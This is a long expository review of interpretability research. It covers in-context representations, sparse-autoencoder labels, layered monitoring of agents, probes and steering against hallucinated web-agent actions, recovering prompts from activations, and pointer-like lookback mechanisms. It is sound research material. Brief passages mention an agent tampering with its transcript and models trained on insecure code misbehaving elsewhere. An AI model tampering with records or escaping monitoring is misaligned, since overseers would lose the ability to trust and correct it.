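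Arditi reproduced the grid but proposed a simpler cause. An *induction circuit* is a pair of attention mechanisms that lets a model repeat word pairs: if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model predicts "bird" the next time it reads "apple". On a random walk every such pair is a valid step, so the model can do the task without a map. One half of the circuit copies information about the previous word into the current position. The previous word is always a neighbor, so each word's average becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbors:

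$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of word $i$. A single round of this mixing turned 16 random vectors into a clear grid. In Llama, disabling the 32 attention heads that most strongly copy the previous word reduced accuracy from about 90% to 30% and broke up the grid. Disabling the top 32 heads of the circuit's other half reduced accuracy to about 40% but left the grid in place, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the grid produces the right answers. Disabling 32 random heads had little effect. Arditi concedes that the mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late, since the heads that copy the previous word already do so at the start of the text.

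Two other experiments suggest, without proving, that copying is only part of the explanation. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of successive words in a walk trace a straighter path in Gemma-2-27B as the context grows. The effect was almost the same whether or not the five-word test walk had already appeared in the context. They take this as evidence against pure copying, but they excluded only repeated stretches of four or more words, and an induction circuit needs only repeated pairs.

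Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. With equal amounts of each, Llama-3.1-8B's activations showed both shapes at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. The researchers would expect pair-copying to produce a single blend instead. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to the last token of a ring walk moved predictions about 45% of the way toward the grid, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. They also patched in activations from runs on the other graph, which raised the probability of neighbors never shown in the receiving prompt. But those activations may have carried over a copied answer, because the model had just processed the other graph. They conclude that the model both copies pairs and infers structure.

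Even if the map is real, the model may be unable to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) replicated the original result on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. The models reliably predicted valid neighbors when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new turn, although the map in their activations was just as good. They also mostly failed to apply a simple rule, such as "two steps down", from examples, but did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Agents usually have to respond in a new turn, because special tokens separate a tool's output from the model's next message. An interpreter who finds such a map in an agent's activations therefore cannot assume that it will guide the next action.

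Plainly stating a new order may work better than giving a long list of examples. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that a scrambled order of the days of the week was the only valid one. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt and compared the distances between the seven days' activations with the distances between the days in the scrambled order and in the ordinary one. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the correlation was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the ordinary one. The scrambled order dominated even when the prompt only mentioned a day in passing. When they replaced one day's activation with another's, the model answered with the day that followed the other one in the scrambled order, so it was evidently using this arrangement of the activations.

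This differs from the weekday result of Park and colleagues partly because of where in the sentence the researchers looked. David and Fomin also found the ordinary order at the token for the day itself, but the stated order was dominant by the end of the sentence. Model size also mattered. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the ordinary order, and Llama-3.1-8B formed no map of the stated order.

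### When a feature is active and what it means

In 2021, years before sparse autoencoders became common, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a related problem in BERT, an early Google language model. For each neuron they studied, they collected the sentences that activated it most. These sentences could share an obvious theme in one dataset and an equally obvious but different theme in another. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion. The neuron encoded something more complicated than either theme, and each dataset covered only a narrow range of English.

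Sparse autoencoders are supposed to provide units with one meaning each. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked this with published features for Llama 3.1. A coffee feature at layer 18 was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, more strongly in sentences closer to the subject, and was less sensitive to context than some others. But a feature at layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was also active on the first letters of "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Another feature, whose label was about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was just as active on a photographer's exposure settings.

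Someone who prefers to read activations alone can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that context may determine when a feature is active without changing what it means. A "not shipped" feature ought to become active only after the order record shows no carrier scan, or it would be useless. The growing dimensionality, the changing correlations and the 80% overlap are compatible with this reply, because they concern which features are active and when. Lubana and colleagues' dimensionality estimate even assumes a fixed dictionary, with only the distribution of the coefficients changing along the text. The reply also fits Arditi's account of the grid, in which the activation for "apple" still contains "apple" along with a trace of the word before it.

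The reply to the misleading labels is that the features need better ones, such as "the word 'exposure'" or "the letters 'coff'". These labels restore a constant meaning but leave out some of what the interpreter wanted to know. Someone who learns only that the word "exposure" is present must use other features or the text to find out whether the passage is about chemicals or cameras. The reply works less well for the BERT neurons, because their constant meaning, if they had one, was too complicated for a simple label.

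The reply does not cover the reordered weekdays, where the rule in the prompt changed how the days related to one another. Two nearby activations therefore no longer meant consecutive days of the ordinary week. A single activation would not have revealed the new order, so David and Fomin had to run the model with the same rule for all seven days and compare the results.

Context can also create a concept that an existing dictionary may not have. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) put a short story about Bob, who rode a desert animal in Egypt, before the names of various objects. The story produced a direction that separated "camel" from "lizard", which an interpreter would struggle to name without having read the story. In Llama, this direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for things found in a desert (a cosine of −0.04), while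 in Gemma the two overlapped (0.47).

Similarly, *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models address facts by whether they were mentioned first, second and so on. If so, an activation might represent "the second order in the list", and a reader would need the list to know which order that is. The reply fails completely if a direction reverses during a conversation, as some factuality directions do, because the same score then means "true" at one point and "false" at another.

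## The case for explaining the whole agent, with its tools and environment

A researcher who has every activation and every word in the context window may still be unable to explain why an agent's run failed. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures come from interactions among the model, its memory, its tools and other agents, so explaining each part separately doesn't explain the whole system. The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* reports that most interpretability work still concerns static or single-step outputs.

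### Why explanations of the parts may not add up

Zhu and colleagues accept that existing methods work on individual parts of an agent. They imagine an investigator who wants to know why an agent failed. The investigator has maps of the pixels that influenced its vision system, attention weights for the words that influenced its language model, and a log of its tool calls. These records have no common unit, so the investigator can't use them to tell whether a misread image contributed more to the failure than a badly chosen tool.

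Errors can also take several steps to surface. In one of their examples, an agent misperceives something at step $t$. The mistake limits its reasoning at $t+2$, affects its choice of tool at $t+4$ and makes an action fail at $t+7$. Someone who explained only the last step might find that the agent had acted sensibly on what it then believed. When software serves many users at once, a failure may come from two requests competing for the same resource, which no explanation of either request alone would reveal.

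Their most technical example is SHAP, a common method for dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ parts, and $v(S)$ measures how well the system works with only the parts in $S$. The formula needs $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets. Zhu and colleagues object that for an agent most of these values are undefined or trivially zero, since an agent that perceives nothing can't plan.

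Suppose the online shop's assistant has four parts (the model, its two tools and the program that connects them) and works only when all four are present. Then $v$ is 1 for the full set and 0 for every other subset, and each part gets a credit of exactly 1/4. These credits are correctly calculated, but they don't help explain a particular failure, because they are the same whichever part caused it.

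This is a good objection to removing whole parts. An investigator could instead leave every part in place, change one part's output (such as the wording of the order record), and rerun the agent. Zhu and colleagues offer no experiments, so they haven't shown that this kind of test would fail too.

### A layered explanation

Zhu, Gandhi and others developed the argument in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They want interpretability methods to develop alongside agents' abilities, vary by layer of the agent, and stay in use throughout its deployment. Their framework, ATLIS, has five layers of analysis, each applied at five stages: before deployment, during rollout, in normal operation, in response to an incident, and in learning from it afterward. The Vector Institute, a research institute in Toronto where several of them work, has published a chart of the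 layers and stages. The table below summarizes two of the stages.

| Layer | In normal operation | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Track actions and flag unusual ones | Judge severity and isolate the actions involved |
| Model internals | Sample a few important activations and circuits | Trace the failure to specific activations or circuits |
| Links between internals and reasoning | Compare the agent's reasoning with the expected pattern | Find the planning or memory step that went wrong |
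| Several agents | Watch messages, delegation and shared resources | Decide whether one agent failed or the coordination did |
| Safety | Check actions against limits, then log, warn, block or shut down | Contain the harm and call in a person |

Lightweight monitoring of behavior runs continuously, while the resource-intensive analysis of circuits is done only after an incident. The framework therefore keeps the study of activations, but as one of five layers.

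Zhu and colleagues illustrate the framework with a medical system whose referrals to palliative care begin to diverge from the usual pattern. The behavior layer flags the drift. The three middle layers trace it to a handoff between components and to the weight the system gives its memories. The safety layer then brings in a clinician. They say that model-centric methods would miss this failure because it developed through interactions over time. But they report no measurements for this case and no comparison with a model-centric method, so it explains how the framework should work but doesn't test it.

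*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a related study that shares two authors with the ICML paper, provides somewhat better evidence. It analyzed traces of agents' runs and found that inconsistent state tracking, such as losing track of what the agent has already done, was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs. Reading one activation would not reveal such a pattern. However, the study found it in written traces, so the result supports reading the whole transcript at least as much as it supports studying the environment. It also doesn't explain why the model lost track, which might be a question about activations.

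### Three assumptions that agents can break

Aghzal and colleagues argue that interpretability research has succeeded mostly on tasks that satisfy three assumptions, and that agents can violate all three.

They use *localizability* for the assumption that a small set of token positions and model components, within a single step, accounts for the behavior. This holds for grammatical agreement, where one noun determines the verb. Researchers can compare "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The key to the cabinet is" and look for the attention heads that carry information from the noun. But an agent's next action may depend on a combination of its task, the current web page and its earlier actions. Researchers then have no obvious word to change, and many components may each contribute a little.

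*Stationarity* means that experimental conditions stay comparable from step to step. Activation patching works best when the two runs being compared differ in one controlled respect. But every action lengthens an agent's context window and may change the website, so two steps rarely differ in only one way. A bad decision may also cause no visible trouble for several steps, so an interpreter who studies the step where the run fails may be studying the wrong one.

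The last assumption is that the model is a *closed system*, meaning that everything that determines the outcome is inside it. This does not hold when a website is down for maintenance, because a click that usually works will fail.

Aghzal and colleagues use these assumptions to separate two kinds of failure. In a surface-level failure, the model makes an error in its immediate output, such as leaving a closing parenthesis out of the code that identifies a link. In a trajectory-level failure, the individual actions may be well formed but the plan is wrong. One agent, told to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com, went to Wikipedia instead. Aghzal and colleagues think existing methods can explain many surface-level failures but fall short on trajectory-level ones.

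### The web-agent study

To test this, they studied agents that try to use web page elements that don't exist. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites for 300 episodes of up to ten page interactions each. At each step the model received the task, up to three of its previous steps, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions. It had to write one sentence of reasoning and then an action from the list. The researchers counted any action that wasn't on the list as hallucinated, and 32.6% of the 2,071 actions were hallucinated by this definition.

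For example, when the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car retailer CarMax's site, the model tried to type into a box labeled "Search make, model, or keyword". The list contained no such box, but the model could have clicked a link labeled "Shop". To see how such choices formed, the researchers applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the *logit lens*. In the failing cases, the outputs from layers 21 to 27 converged on generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24, the model often produced the Chinese word for "search" before switching to English. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model had settled on a general strategy without adapting it to the page.

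#### The search for a cause

They first looked for responsible components by multiplying each layer's MLP output by ten, one layer at a time, and separately adding noise to each attention head. Most changes had little effect on valid actions. Some caused hallucinations, but unnatural ones, such as the string "VAR-" followed by a 1 and a long row of zeros.

They then adjusted several components at once, in more than 40 combinations. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head at layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs at layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions, so that the model chose a listed action instead, and broke 2.4% of the valid ones.

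Next they looked for the responsible part of the prompt in cases where the model had named a "Search" element. They added noise to one part of the prompt, then restored the original activations in one place at a time and measured how much the probability of "Search" recovered. The probability fell to 0.33 with noise in the action list, but stayed near 0.67 with noise in the task description or at the start of the code that names the page element.

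Restoring the activation at layer 27 recovered 0.36 of the probability, which Aghzal and colleagues cite as evidence that the list matters. But layer 27 is the model's last, and restoring the final activation at the point of prediction almost restores the prediction itself, wherever in the model it was computed. The drop to 0.33 is better evidence, though it doesn't show which property of the list causes the model's error.

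In the November 2026 version of the study, Aghzal and colleagues put noise into the action list on steps where the agent had chosen a valid action. In half of these steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from the record of its earlier actions. The noise changed the agent's decision only when the list was the only source of the element, so an experiment on the list alone would miss part of what the agent relied on.

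The researchers also tried to build the matched pairs that patching requires. They took runs that began with a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the model again. It hallucinated in only 38% of cases and chose another valid action in the rest. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages had fallen to 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary.

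Aghzal and colleagues take this as a failure of stationarity, and it does rule out swapping activations between the two runs at later steps. But at the step where the researchers removed the action, the 38% look usable. In each of these pairs, the two runs have the same task and page and differ by one entry in a list, but one produces a valid action and the other a hallucination. The pairs may not represent natural hallucinations, and the missing entry shifts the positions of later tokens, but researchers could still patch the activation at the last token of the prompt.

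#### Predicting and preventing the failure

Linear probes gave much better results. The researchers trained them on the residual stream to distinguish hallucinated from valid actions, and kept each episode entirely within the training, development or test set. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.80. Given a random pair of one hallucinated and one valid action, it scored the hallucinated one higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

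Aghzal and colleagues infer that the model had already committed to the hallucination. The probe might instead have detected conditions that make a hallucination likely, such as a page with no obvious route to the goal. They did not compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the prompt's text, a comparison that would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Steering provides evidence about causes. The researchers took the probe's weights $w$, divided each by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the corresponding activation value, and reversed the sign so that the vector pointed toward valid actions:

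$$\hat v=-\frac{w/\sigma}{\|w/\sigma\|}$$

Steering worked best at layer 17, at the token where the model begins to name the page element. At a strength of $\alpha=40$, it fixed 85% of hallucinated actions and broke 7% of valid ones. Doubling the strength fixed none and broke 97%. At the end of the prompt, the best setting fixed only 41% and broke 11%, so the early signal had some influence, but much less than the later one.

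If the rates held for all 2,071 actions, the best combination of component changes would reduce the share of hallucinations from 32.6% to about 31%, and steering would reduce it to between 9% and 10%. This complicates the claim that the failure can't be localized. Many components may have contributed to it, but steering along one direction, at one layer and one token, could correct most of the failures. Aghzal and colleagues reply that this doesn't identify the components or the parts of the prompt that produced the direction's effect. That is true, but someone who only wanted to prevent the failure wouldn't need to identify them.

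The direction was less useful when the researchers changed the action list from JSON, a notation for structured data, to a numbered list in markdown, a simple text format. They asked the model to answer in the new format but kept the tasks and the codes for the page elements the same. The probes became much less accurate, and the share of hallucinations that steering fixed fell from 85% (35 of 41) to 58% (18 of 31), while the share of valid actions it broke stayed at 7%. These samples are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers did not report training a probe on both formats, which might have produced a direction that works in either.

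Aghzal and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on ordinary text. The features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. They suggest that autoencoders need training on agents' runs to learn concepts such as keeping track of a goal. But they chose layer 27 because of the patching result, which is weak evidence of where the model forms its decision. Layers 17 and 18, where the probes and steering worked, would have been better choices.

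### What only the environment explains

The study gives more support to reading the context window than to studying the website. The list of actions was in the window, so anyone with the prompt and the model's answer can tell whether an action was hallucinated. The change from JSON to markdown altered the text, not the websites. The early probe predicted many failures from one activation, without access to the site. The November version of the study still lists localizability and stationarity among the assumptions that agents break, but no longer lists the closed system.

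The probability of a whole run shows more exactly where the environment comes in. Let $c_k$ be the context window at step $k$, $a_k$ the agent's action, $\mathcal{E}_k$ the state of the environment and $o_{k+1}$ the text that comes back. Given the environment's initial state,

$$P(\text{run})=\prod_k P(a_k\mid c_k)\;P(o_{k+1}\mid \mathcal{E}_k,a_k)$$

The first factor describes the model's choice and doesn't contain $\mathcal{E}_k$, so the real state of the website adds nothing to an explanation of that choice. Methods that attribute an agent's action to parts of its history, including the one in *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concern this factor. The second factor describes what the action leads to and depends on $\mathcal{E}_k$.

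The web-agent study counted a hallucination as fixed if the steered model chose any action on the list, even one that didn't help complete the task. It did not measure whether actions succeeded on the website. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out that some consequences of an agent's tool use become visible only after execution. A probe that runs before the action can't observe them.

The environment also determines what the agent sees next, which matters when asking how a run might have gone differently. Suppose an interpreter suspects that an agent failed at step 7 because of a choice at step 3. To test this, the interpreter has to change the choice and see which pages the agent then reaches. The original transcript doesn't contain those pages, so the interpreter needs the live site or a good copy of it. This need is the strongest reason in the web-agent study for including the environment,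 since the altered runs reached noticeably different pages after a single step.

Checking whether the text in the context window is accurate also requires looking outside it. The researchers' program built each list of actions from the page. If the program missed a real search box, the model's attempt to use it would count as a hallucination. An agent can even be wrong about what kind of environment it is in, as some Claude models were when they mistook the internet for a simulation.

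The program that runs the agent is also part of the explanation. In this study, it gave the model no more than three previous steps. If an agent made a mistake on step 1 and repeated it on step 6, its activations might show no trace of the earlier attempt. The context window would show that the record was missing, but a researcher would have to read the code to learn that the program always drops older steps.

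### Whether careful tools or behavioral tests are enough

Aghzal and colleagues consider the objection that existing interpretability methods would work on agents if researchers designed their experiments more carefully. They agree that these methods give partial insights, and cite their own patching and probing results. But they argue that when many components contribute to a behavior, testing them one at a time soon becomes unmanageable, and that comparisons between runs fail as the number of variables grows.

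The study is limited evidence for such a general reply. It covers one small model and one kind of task, and the researchers acknowledge that they tried only some of the available methods. They expect the same difficulties with other agents, such as coding agents whose early misdiagnosis of a bug shapes every later repair, but they have not tested this. The attribution graph from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 did trace an answer through an exchange with a tool, although the exchange was short and the tool returned a single number.

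Another objection is that developers can make agents reliable by testing their behavior, without examining activations. Aghzal and colleagues reply that behavioral tests are necessary but show only that an agent fails and when, not which computation is responsible. Tests may also miss rare failures. If researchers knew which mechanisms commit a model to a plan, developers could monitor those mechanisms and stop some failures before the agent acts.

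The study's example is a weak case for such monitoring, because a few lines of code could catch every failure in it by comparing each proposed action with the list and rejecting hallucinated ones before they reached the website. The probe is less reliable, since it ranks a hallucinated action below a valid one a fifth of the time. Monitoring activations would be more useful for failures that no simple rule can recognize, such as choosing a real link that leads away from the goal.

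The check is also so simple that the study may not have isolated trajectory-level failures. Aghzal and colleagues describe surface-level failures as errors visible in the output, but their example, a link with a missing parenthesis, would also fail to match the list. The most common hallucinations reflected a mistaken strategy, but the 32.6% may include simple copying errors. If it does, the researchers were looking for a single mechanism behind several kinds of failure, which would make any mechanism harder to find.

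They also argue that better training doesn't remove the need for interpretability. Training reduces failures, they say, but it can also change a model in ways that behavioral tests don't detect. For example, other researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated situations.

#### How to tell whether an explanation is right

These disputes are hard to settle partly because, according to Aghzal and colleagues, there are no interpretability benchmarks for agents. They say such a benchmark would need an environment and a representative set of runs as well as a task and a model. It would also need a record of what went wrong in each run and what triggered it, and a definition of a correct explanation. The web-agent study lacked this information, so when the model named a nonexistent search box, the researchers did not know which part of the prompt it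 had relied on and could not check their methods against a correct answer.

Zhu and colleagues propose synthetic benchmarks in which designers build in the failures. For the shop's assistant, a designer could plant an outdated policy page, wait for the assistant to give a wrong answer several steps later, and see whether an explanation identifies the page. Zhu and colleagues would also judge explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they represent the model's internals.

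Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a way to test an explanation without knowing the true cause, based on the idea that a good explanation should help people predict what the model will do when the input changes. For instance, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. Researchers could test an explanation of a single decision by an agent by editing the text in the context window. To test an explanation of a failure that developed over many steps, they would also need an environment that could respond to the agent's new actions.

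## How much of the context an activation already contains

If an activation already contained all the text before it, an interpreter might not need that text separately. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to support this, because it proves that two different prompts almost never give the same activation at the last token. But experiments on how models answer questions about earlier text suggest that, at some layers, the part of the activation that determines the answer is only a pointer to a place in the text.

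### The theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final-layer activation at the last token of a prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. The theorem holds for all prompts up to some maximum length, after any finite number $T$ of training steps. With probability one over the random starting weights,

$$s\neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

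The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so that no single setting has a positive probability. Training must use gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each component of the model must be real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Attention and the smooth functions common in MLPs satisfy this, but a function with a kink does not.

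The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

$$g(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|_2^2$$

A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they first differ at token $i$, for example, an attention head can be set so that the last position attends almost entirely to token $i$. Random starting weights then have zero probability of landing where $g=0$. A step of gradient descent almost never maps a region of weight space that has volume to one that has none, so the result still holds after training. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

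The theorem has exceptions, but someone would have to build them, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary identical vectors, so that swapping them in a prompt would change nothing. It also establishes only that activations differ, not by how much.

### Rebuilding the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. Suppose the prompt is "no carrier scan", with each word a single token:

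1. SIPIT runs the model on candidate first tokens and compares each resulting activation with the observed one at position 1. Only "no" matches.
2. It keeps "no", tries candidates for the next token, and compares with the observed activation at position 2. Only "carrier" matches.
3. It keeps "no carrier" and finds "scan" in the same way.

SIPIT can recover tokens one at a time because an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, recovering three tokens takes at most 150,771 trials. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first and usually takes far fewer trials.

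The researchers compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched. The smallest distance at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times the threshold for a match. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no matches. SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts it was tested on from GPT-2-small's activations, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt.

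Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2 with 10-token prompts. Their method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it searched for longer and checked up to 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000. One wrong token corrupted every token after it, but the mismatch with the observed activations then rose sharply, so the method could detect its failures. On the same kind of prompt, the published SIPIT code recovered every one.

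### Precision, length and cost

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) shows that if the two closest activations in a set are a distance $m$ apart, errors smaller than $m/2$ cannot merge any pair. In tests on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, rounding the activations to 8 bits per number produced no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, not the activations that an interpreter would store.

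Von Strauss also reports that prompts become harder to tell apart as they lengthen from 16 to 512 tokens, but the evidence is weak. The measure divides the distance between two activations by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. Two unrelated texts differ at many more positions when they are 512 tokens long than when they are 16, so the ratio would fall even if the distances stayed the same, and distances between nearest neighbors did stay fairly stable. Neither study set out to compare very long prompts that differ in one early word, which would be a more relevant test for agents. Two runs of the shop's assistant would differ in this way if only one order record showed a carrier scan.

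A single activation also has a hard limit on how much context it can hold. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) points out that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. By the same arithmetic, an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 numbers, could hold about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. More tokens of real text would fit, because real text is more predictable. But a million tokens at one bit each would need about fifteen times the capacity of that activation, so some different contexts of that length would have to produce the same activation. The activations at all positions together have no such limit, because their number grows with the text.

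Recovering the context can also take too long. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT took 549 seconds to recover 10 tokens. At that rate, recovering an agent's context of 100,000 tokens would take about two months on one processor, not counting the extra time needed to run the model on longer text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. Nobody has done that for SIPIT's hardest case, a single activation. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

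### What recovery gives the interpreter

SIPIT outputs the prompt, so someone who runs it before interpreting an activation has both the activation and the text, just like someone who had the transcript from the start. Even if SIPIT took little compute, it would not show that an interpreter can do without the context. Recovering the prompt would be useful if the transcript were missing or if an agent had tampered with it. Li and colleagues also rebuilt text from activations, as part of their test of verbalizers.

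An activation is like a fingerprint, which identifies a person only to someone who has prints to compare it with, and doesn't reveal the person's height. SIPIT can identify a prompt because it can use the model's weights to compute an activation for every candidate and compare it with the original. A probe that computes one dot product doesn't make this comparison.

Nikolaou and colleagues go further, arguing that if a probe fails to find something in a last-token activation, the information was still there, and that this gives studies based on probes a sound foundation. The first part follows from the theorem, at least for prompts short enough to fit. But the theorem covers every property of the prompt, including whether it has an odd number of letters. If all of these count as contained in the activation, an interpreter learns nothing about this model in particular from being told that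 an activation contains "the order has not shipped". The useful questions are whether a simple tool can extract the information and whether the model uses it.

### Information present and information used

The inversion experiments include a clear case of information that the model does not use. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered prompts from last-layer activations. The model needs only the activation at the last position to predict the next token. No later layer carries the others forward, so changing them would not alter the prediction, although together they determine the whole prompt.

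Information can also fail to reach the answer from an activation that does matter. Let $Z$ be the correct answer to a question about the prompt, $R$ the final activation, $S$ the scores that the model computes from it for each candidate answer, and $\hat Z$ the candidate with the highest score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) relates them by

$$I(Z;R)\;\ge\; I(Z;S)\;\ge\; I(Z;\hat Z)$$

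where $I$ measures how much each quantity reveals about $Z$. Each step from $R$ to $S$ to $\hat Z$ can lose information but cannot add any. Suppose the shop's assistant always scores "not shipped" at 5, and scores "shipped" at 2 if the parcel has shipped and at 1 if it has not. It always answers "not shipped", but anyone who saw the scores would know the truth every time.

A probe can therefore do better than the model it reads. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. On trials the model got wrong, a linear probe on the last layer still found the correct answer 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance. An interpreter who relied on the probe on those trials would have concluded that the model had the answer and wrongly predicted that it would respond correctly.

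Deleting information is another way to check whether a model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read a measure of distance, the depth of nesting, and which bracket was currently open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the open bracket ruined it. The two interventions are of different kinds, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the first result alone shows that a model may not use information that a probe can read.

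Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, patching activations from the middle layers changed the count even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that an activation is unimportant, so probing one vector may miss important parts of the context.

### Activations that work as pointers

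A model can answer a question about earlier text by using attention to retrieve the answer from an earlier position. Until then, its latest activation needs only enough information to direct attention to that position.

Take two people and two objects:

- **Prompt A:** Nadia has the key. Omar has the map. Who has the map?
- **Prompt B:** Omar has the map. Nadia has the key. Who has the map?

The answer to both prompts is Omar, who comes second in A and first in B. If we copy the activation at the last token of A into the same position in B, at a middle layer, and let the model finish, its output depends on what the activation contained.

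| What the activation from A carries | Answer in B after patching |
|---|---|
| The name "Omar" | Omar |
| The object in question, "the map" | Omar |
| "The second person mentioned" | Nadia |

If the model now answers "Nadia", it has used the position. The same vector led to Omar in one prompt and to Nadia in the other. An interpreter who decoded it perfectly without having either prompt would know that the answer was the second person but not who that was.

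#### From binding to lookback

Research on this question began with how models keep track of who goes with what. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a shared label, or binding ID, to the activations of things that belong together. For an attribute $a$ in pair $k$, such as a country, the activation would be

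$$\Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ the label. They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the labels on the countries. Accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to 0%, because the model now matched each person with the other's country. Swapping the labels on the people as well restored it to 97%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

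These labels are attached to the people and countries in the text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced what happens at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. They used short stories in which, for instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model uses a mechanism they call a lookback. It stores an *address* (whether the drink came first or second) next to the drink itself, the *payload*. When the model is asked the question, it forms a *pointer* at the last token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload.

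To test this, they ran Llama-3-70B on one story whose answer was the second drink, coffee, and another whose answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story. Between layers 34 and 52, the copy made the model answer "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story but not the answer to either original question. After layer 56, the copy made the model answer "tea". So the activation carried a reference to the first drink at the earlier layers and the drink itself at the later ones. The model already answered all 80 test stories correctly, so the result describes only successful retrieval.

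#### Facts by order of mention

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Yufa Zhou asks whether such pointers are the same in every prompt. The hypothesis is that the activation at the last token, for context $C$ and question $q$, is approximately

$$h_\ell(C,q)\approx c_C+a_p$$

Here $c_C$ is a part specific to the context, and $a_p$ is an address for the $p$-th fact, which is the same in all contexts. If this is right, the difference $a_2-a_1$ computed from one set of lists should redirect a question in a list with entirely different names.

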